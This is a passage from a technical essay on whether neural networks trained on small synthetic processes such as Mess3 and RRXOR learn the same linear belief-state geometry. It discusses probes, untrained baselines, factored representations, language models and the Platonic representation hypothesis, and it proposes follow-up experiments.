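For FRDN and RRXOR, one direction is too few to represent the beliefs. Mess3 has enough directions, but they represent logarithms of probability ratios. The probabilities are linear in the belief, so these logarithms are nonlinear in it. The theorem therefore explains why two good predictors of Mess3 share a triangle whose sides bow slightly outward in two directions of their last layers, but not why either should contain the straight-sided triangle.

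A trained transformer seems to contain more than the swollen version. A linear probe on the logarithms alone has a mean squared error of about 0.0035, as mentioned earlier, summed over the coordinates for three-token contexts. Longer contexts should change this little, since old tokens have little effect. Shai and colleagues measured an error of 0.0004 in their transformer's last layer. Even if they averaged over the coordinates, which would make the sum 0.0012, that is only about a third of the error from the logarithms alone. Adding the latest token to the probe's inputs hardly lowers the 0.0035, so a leftover token embedding doesn't explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that training produces a straighter copy of the beliefs than the output needs, at least at that stage of training.

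### When predictions are only close

No two trained networks give exactly the same probabilities, and the theorem's conclusion can fail badly when the probabilities are only close. Suppose a token's true probability is 0.0001 in some context. One network predicts this exactly, and another predicts 0.00000001. The second network's loss is higher by only about 0.0008 nats, but its log-probability is off by 9.2. The two networks' last layers could therefore be far apart in that context, even though their predictions are almost equally good.

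In RRXOR, some tokens are impossible in some contexts, and in Moon, one *a* cannot directly follow another. The exact log-ratios are infinite in these cases, so a network's log-ratios can keep growing for as long as training continues. In Mess3, the exact log-ratios are finite because no token's probability ever falls below 0.114. An excess loss of 0.0002 nats in Mess3 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 in the log-probabilities.

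Small output weights cause a separate problem. If the output vectors barely differ along some direction of h, two networks can have very different values of h along it and still make nearly the same predictions. Even a language model with enough tokens to meet the theorem's condition could have many such directions.

### Fractals before training

Some of the agreement might come from the architecture. A plain recurrent network updates its hidden state by

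h_new = tanh(W h + u_x)

where u_x is the vector for the new token. The hyperbolic tangent never increases distances. If W shrinks every distance to at most a fraction ρ of its size, with ρ below 1, then each token moves the whole space into a smaller copy of itself. Contexts with the same last token form a cluster, those with the same last two tokens form a smaller cluster inside it, and so on. If the clusters don't overlap, this is a fractal, built in the same way as the nested triangles of Mess3. Nothing in the argument requires training, and random starting weights that are small enough have this property.

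The simplest case shows how close such a figure can come to the true beliefs. The state is a point in a plane, and each step shrinks it by a factor of ρ, then adds the corner of an equilateral triangle assigned to that step's token. The only fact about Mess3 this uses is that it has three tokens. The table gives the share of variance in the exact Mess3 beliefs that an affine probe of this state would explain, for three-token contexts weighted by probability.

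| What the probe receives | Variance explained | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest token only | 82% | 0.30 |
| Untrained state, ρ = 0.3 | 94% | 0.17 |
| Untrained state, ρ = 0.5 | 97% | 0.12 |
| Exact next-token log-probabilities | 99.3% | 0.06 |

These numbers help reconcile the published baselines. Riechers and colleagues report a high error for networks with random weights and take this as confirmation that training, not architecture, produces the geometry. Ehrlich and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.83 in untrained transformers. Both results can hold because an untrained state can explain 97% of the variance and still have several times the error of the trained Mess3 transformer, whose root mean square error was between 0.02 and 0.035. The random-weight control is good evidence that the precise geometry is learned, but architecture may still contribute, since training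 may start from a rough version and only have to correct it.

A transformer with small random weights spreads its attention almost evenly over the context, instead of shrinking a state from step to step. Each position therefore holds roughly its own token plus an average of all the tokens so far. This mixture also correlates with the Mess3 belief, which depends mostly on the latest token and on which tokens have been common recently. So the two kinds of network could both start out crudely resembling Mess3, but for different reasons.

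The Bloch Walk is a better test, because contexts that share recent tokens don't necessarily have similar beliefs. The contexts 01 and 10 both return the belief to the centre of the disc, while 11 takes it to a height of −0.511. An untrained network with ρ below one half places 01 closer to 11 than to 10, since the last token dominates. FRDN's geometry differs even more from what contraction produces. During a long run of *b*'s, a contracting network settles towards a fixed point, but the true belief keeps turning. To predict FRDN well over long runs, a network has to learn not to contract in that direction. A good fit on these processes is therefore less likely than a good fit on Mess3 to be a product of the starting weights, although FRDN has few belief states, which weakens it as evidence.

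### Why trained networks might still store beliefs linearly

Riechers and colleagues point out that the probability of any future sequence w is ηT^(w)**1**, which is linear in the belief η. This gives beliefs an advantage as a code, because a network that stores η, or any affine copy of it, can compute the probability of every possible future with linear operations alone. But a network trained on next-token prediction has to output logarithms, and it can also combine independent pieces of evidence by adding logarithms. The crude recurrence described earlier predicts Mess3 quite well this way. It isn't obvious in advance which of the two codes a network would learn.

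The path gradient descent takes during training could favour linear representations of beliefs. A network with small starting weights responds almost linearly to its input, and training then makes that response nonlinear only as far as needed to reduce the loss. This would favour smooth functions of the context over a lookup table like the one above. In both the Mess3 and RRXOR transformers, Shai and colleagues found that the probe's error fell along with the loss during training, as one would expect if training gradually refined a linear copy of the beliefs. But the probe would probably also improve if the network were learning a mildly curved copy, so the correlation can't identify the cause.

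A less interesting explanation is the network's width. If a network holds many curved functions of the belief, a regression can combine them so that their curvature cancels. A probe with 64 or 256 inputs could then recover a straight-sided triangle even if no part of the network uses one. The affine fit would be real, but it would mostly reflect the number of functions available to the probe.

Two experiments could help separate these explanations. The first is to train progressively narrower networks to the same loss. If width is responsible, the affine fit should get worse as the network approaches the smallest size that can still predict well, whereas the fit should persist if training is biased towards linear beliefs. The second is to start from a hand-built solution such as Goldstein's and continue training with a small penalty on large weights. Prediction loss alone would not change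 a network that already predicts perfectly, so if its activations drifted towards the belief geometry, that would be direct evidence that training is biased towards it.

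## How well do small synthetic processes test universality?

With a synthetic process, experimenters know the right answer before training starts, which they rarely do for models trained on text or images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what common object those models' representations would be converging to. For a process such as Mess3, an experimenter can also run every context of up to eight tokens through a network instead of just a sample.

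The prediction has sometimes failed. No single layer of the RRXOR transformer held the belief geometry, and transformers with one attention head learned an incomplete version of the Mess3 figure when x was above 1/3. But some processes are much easier tests than others.

### Which processes are demanding?

A good test process has next-token degeneracy and many more distinct beliefs than the probe has inputs. The table lists the processes roughly from weakest to strongest test. Balcells and colleagues designed the Arch, Wing and Strata families of processes for their study of language models.

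| Process | Coordinates in a belief | Coordinates that next-token probabilities can reveal | Distinct beliefs in the contexts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 2 | 2 | thousands |
| Bloch Walk | 2 | 2 | up to 13,121 |
| Moon | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Arch | 3 | 2 | thousands |
| FRDN | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| RRXOR | 4 | 1 | 36 |
| Wing and Strata | 2 | 1 | thousands |

Mess3 is the weakest test because two simpler explanations, next-token prediction and memory of the last few tokens, can explain most of a good fit. Balcells and colleagues tested the memory explanation by prompting language models with ordinary Mess3 sequences and with sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. With α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the usual setting for small networks, their probes recovered the beliefs no better from the ordinary sequences than from the others. The Bloch Walk is a slightly stronger test because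 contexts that end in the same tokens can lead to quite different beliefs.

Wing is a good example of a stronger process. It has three latent states and two tokens, 0 and 1. In the version Balcells and colleagues use as an illustration, the first and third latent states both emit a 0 with probability 0.01, so next-token probabilities can't distinguish them. But a 0 from the first state takes the process to the second state, where the chance of another 0 is 0.397. A 0 from the third state takes it to the first, where the chance is still 0.01.

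Wing's drawback is that those 0s are rare, so a network that confused the two states would predict only slightly worse, and training might never correct the error. Forgetting worsens prediction much more in RRXOR, where an observer who knows the position in the cycle and remembers the last two bits lowers its loss by a full bit on every third token. The ideal process would have as many beliefs as Wing, and forgetting would worsen prediction as much as it does in RRXOR.

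### What small processes leave out

The minimal generators of all these processes have between three and five dimensions, and most of the small networks have context windows of ten tokens or fewer. There are so few contexts that each one recurs thousands of times in training. Two networks that match on these contexts may still differ on new ones.

The data are also unusually uniform. Riechers and colleagues describe their main processes as stationary and ergodic, meaning that the statistics don't change over time and any long enough sequence displays all of them. They note that language models must also handle data without these properties. Text comes from many sources, and a reader has to infer both which source produced it and what state that source is in.

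In an example from Simplex, each training sequence comes from one of 29 coins with biases evenly spaced from 1/30 to 29/30. After one head, the ideal probability of another rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. If the coin is fair, the expected loss rises from 1 bit to 1.07 bits before coming back down. A belief over 29 coins has 28 coordinates. Some sources in real data are rare, so two networks could easily share beliefs about the common sources and differ on the rare ones, which can't happen with a single stationary process.

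Finally, the networks have far more dimensions than the beliefs. The sixteen networks that Riechers and colleagues trained had 256 activations across their four layers, while the beliefs had two or three coordinates. Every network had room for the full belief geometry, so none had to leave part of it out.

Suppose instead that the data consist of three independent copies of Mess3 and that a network has room for only two of the three belief triangles. All three are equally useful for prediction, so the random seed would probably determine which one the network drops. If the choice is random, two networks keep the same pair only a third of the time. Otherwise they share only one triangle, even though both could be predicting as well as their size allows. Wide networks have room for all three triangles, which makes agreement easier.

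### Processes made of several parts

In their 2026 paper on factored representations, Shai and colleagues tested a larger process. They ran three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk in parallel and merged the five outputs into a single token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. The network received only a number for each token, with no indication that it stood for five separate symbols.

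An ideal predictor could represent its beliefs about this process in two ways. A joint representation follows the minimal generator of the whole process, which has 3^5 = 243 dimensions, so the beliefs vary in 242 dimensions. A factored representation keeps five separate beliefs with two coordinates each, or ten in total. It loses no information because the five parts are independent, so multiplying the separate beliefs recovers the joint one.

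Multiplying the beliefs about each part to get a joint belief isn't an affine map, so factored and joint beliefs have different geometries. Suppose there are two parts with two latent states each. One context makes an observer certain that both parts are in their first state, and another that both are in their second. Halfway between the two joint beliefs, the parts are certain to match, but halfway between the two factored beliefs, each part is independently equally likely to be in either state, so they match with probability 1/2.

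The difference matters for universality because the simplest version of the theory predicts an affine copy of the minimal generator's beliefs, but the transformers learned something closer to the factored representation. In a four-layer network of width 120, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from about 100 before training to 11, whereas the joint beliefs would need 135. Results were similar with contexts of 33 and 101 tokens, and in transformers of width 480, which had room for all 242 dimensions of the joint beliefs.

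Shai and colleagues also varied one part at a time while holding the other four fixed, to see which directions each part used. The parts needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together. The two numbers would be equal if the parts shared no directions, so the subspaces overlap slightly.

The output layer explains some of this. When the parts are independent, a token's log-probability is the sum of five log-probabilities, one per part. As the context changes, these sums can vary in at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 directions. Twelve dimensions are therefore enough for perfect prediction in the last layer, where Shai and colleagues measured the variance.

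Two other findings are harder to explain this way. First, the token embeddings, at the input end of the network, also came to use only about 12 dimensions. Second, the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the parts correlated, so a factored representation no longer allowed the best predictions. Even when half the tokens were random, the transformers dropped to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps and added more only later.

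An affine probe alone might not clearly distinguish the joint geometry from the factored one. After one token, the best affine map from the separate beliefs of the three Mess3 copies to their joint belief explains 74% of the variance. The paper's regressions recover the belief geometry of each part, and its argument for factoring is based on the dimension counts.

Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, but not with GRUs or state-space models. Linear maps recovered all five figures from every network, but the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance varied more. A plain recurrent network of width 32 needed about ten, like the transformers, but one of width 64 needed about 16, and an LSTM of width 32 also needed more than ten. A recurrent network of width 256, wide enough to represent the joint beliefs, was still closer to the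 factored prediction. A probe for the beliefs would have missed these differences between architectures, although the recurrent networks also had two layers instead of four.

This process is larger than the others but is no better a test of next-token degeneracy. Each part's next-symbol probabilities determine its belief, so the experiment tests how networks arrange beliefs, not whether they represent more than they need to predict the next symbol.

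### Belief geometry in language models

Balcells and colleagues tested much larger networks. They used two models each from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families, and ten versions each of Mess3, Arch, Wing and Strata. The models weren't trained on these processes and had to infer each one from a 20,000-token prompt. The researchers chose versions that language models predict well, with fairly low randomness and latent states that change slowly, so the 40 processes aren't a random sample.

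The high R² values, between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, need careful interpretation. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each sequence, using 1,000 of its last 5,000 positions. Qwen3.5-9B has 4,096 activations per position, so infinitely many probes would fit those 1,000 positions perfectly, and only the results on the other 4,000 are informative. Probes for shuffled or random beliefs did very badly on those 4,000, which rules out the simplest kind of overfitting.

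Choosing test positions at random may also inflate R², because beliefs change slowly and a test position usually has a training position nearby with almost the same belief. Testing on a later stretch of the sequence reduced the median R² at the best layer only from 0.986 to 0.970, and testing on a different sequence gave 0.976. R² fell more for Arch. In Qwen3.5-9B, R² for the most slowly changing version of Arch fell from 0.88 to 0.64 on the later stretch and to 0.74 on new sequences.

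When the researchers fitted new probes to the beliefs that a dissimilar version of the process would assign to the same tokens, the fits were poor, as one would expect if the model had inferred the right version. But the fits were better than the similarity between the two sets of beliefs could explain, so the activations also contained information that wasn't specific to one version.

The activations explained the belief better than next-token probabilities did for Wing and Strata, but not for Mess3 or for some versions of Arch. The advantage was generally largest where next-token probabilities left most of the belief unexplained. Balcells and colleagues also shifted beliefs in a direction that leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. Outside the Gemma models, later layers usually kept the change if the edit came in the second half of the network. It is still unclear whether the extra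 information affects predictions for later tokens.

The models represented this geometry even though their predictions were well short of perfect. In the median version of each family, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an ideal observer who remembers only the last three to five tokens. Probes trained to predict the next token from intermediate layers often did better than the model's own output, so the model seems to lose some of the information in its later layers.

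These results make it less likely that belief geometry is peculiar to tiny networks trained on one process. They provide less evidence about architecture, because Balcells and colleagues treat all six models as transformers and compare each with the calculated beliefs, not with the other models. The six models are also even wider relative to the dimension of the beliefs than the small networks.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

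In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. It covers networks that differ in architecture, objective, and even the kind of data they are trained on, such as images and text.

Riechers and colleagues write that their result "supports and refines" this hypothesis. They refine it by identifying what the networks share, which for a process with a known generator is the belief geometry of the minimal generator. This geometry depends only on the data. At least for small processes, this answers the complaint that nobody knows what the networks are converging to.

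These experiments give more limited support to the Platonic representation hypothesis. In each comparison, all the networks learned from the same process, but the hypothesis also covers networks that learn from different data about the same world. It also predicts that agreement increases with capability, and sixteen networks of the same depth and width can't show such a trend.

Recent critics question the evidence for universality from large models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. Large width and the search for the best pair of layers both inflate CKA scores, so the researchers shuffled the captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. With this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from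 0.86 to 0.45.

A local measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models share, held up much better. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also separates relations from distances, but looks for shared relations across the whole set of items as well as among neighbours.

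Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend because it acts on the best of many pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA still rose with language model size, so they consider global convergence an open question. They found that about 88% of the links used in the global measure of shared relations join nearest neighbours, so this measure adds little to the local one.

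Results from the small processes don't settle this dispute, because an affine match is a different standard from the one either side uses. Suppose one network places three contexts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is the nearest neighbour of the first. Another network that stretches the first coordinate by a factor of three puts the second context at (3, 0), so the third is now the nearest. An affine probe fits both networks perfectly, although their distances and nearest neighbours differ. To compare the two lines of research, someone would have to measure neighbour overlap in the small networks too.

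Small processes do help address another criticism, that similarity between two networks doesn't show that either has learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of their similarity to shared architecture. Because a small process has a known target, one can check separately whether networks resemble each other and whether they resemble the target.

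*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more philosophical objection that similar internal structures aren't enough to establish that networks represent the same thing. Knowing the process tells us what the structure might represent, but decoding, the only evidence in the comparison of sixteen networks, can't show that a network uses that structure. The edits to language models are better evidence, because changing the activations to match a different belief moved the predictions towards the ones that belief implies.

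### A stronger test

A small change to RRXOR would give a process that is both degenerate and rich in beliefs. Let the latent process run as before, but flip each emitted bit with probability 0.05. The probability that the next token is 1 becomes

P(1) = 1/2 + 0.45(η₄ − η₅)

so next-token predictions still reveal only one of the four belief coordinates. The noise keeps the observer from ever being quite sure of the position in the cycle, which greatly increases the number of belief states. Contexts of up to ten tokens lead to about 300 of them instead of 36, and contexts of up to 30 tokens lead to more than 3,000. Forgetting is still expensive, because an observer who knows the position in the cycle saves about 0.43 bits on every third token.

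One could train transformers, LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and Mamba on this process, with ten seeds each. If each network took as long to train as Farrugia-Roberts's Mess3 transformers, about 3.7 hours for 10 million steps, all 50 would take roughly 185 hours. The comparison should use checkpoints with equal prediction loss and test them on contexts absent from training. For Mamba, it should include the recurrent state as well as the residual stream.

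A study should require its probes to beat three baselines: the exact next-token log-probabilities, the last few tokens and untrained networks. It should then compare the networks directly by fitting affine maps between their activations in both directions. Fifty networks form 1,225 pairs, of which 225 share an architecture and 1,000 don't. If architecture makes no difference, pairs with different architectures should match as well as pairs that differ only in their seed. This prediction could fail even if every network passes the belief probe.

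The same experiment should then be repeated with narrower networks. A plain one-layer recurrent network of width four has exactly as many hidden units as the belief has coordinates, which leaves no spare dimensions for a probe to exploit. Width restricts a transformer less, because it can look back at earlier tokens, so a difference between the two architectures at small widths would need careful interpretation. Training recurrent networks on three side-by-side copies of the noisy process, with only enough width to represent two, would test whether networks still agree when they can't represent the full belief.
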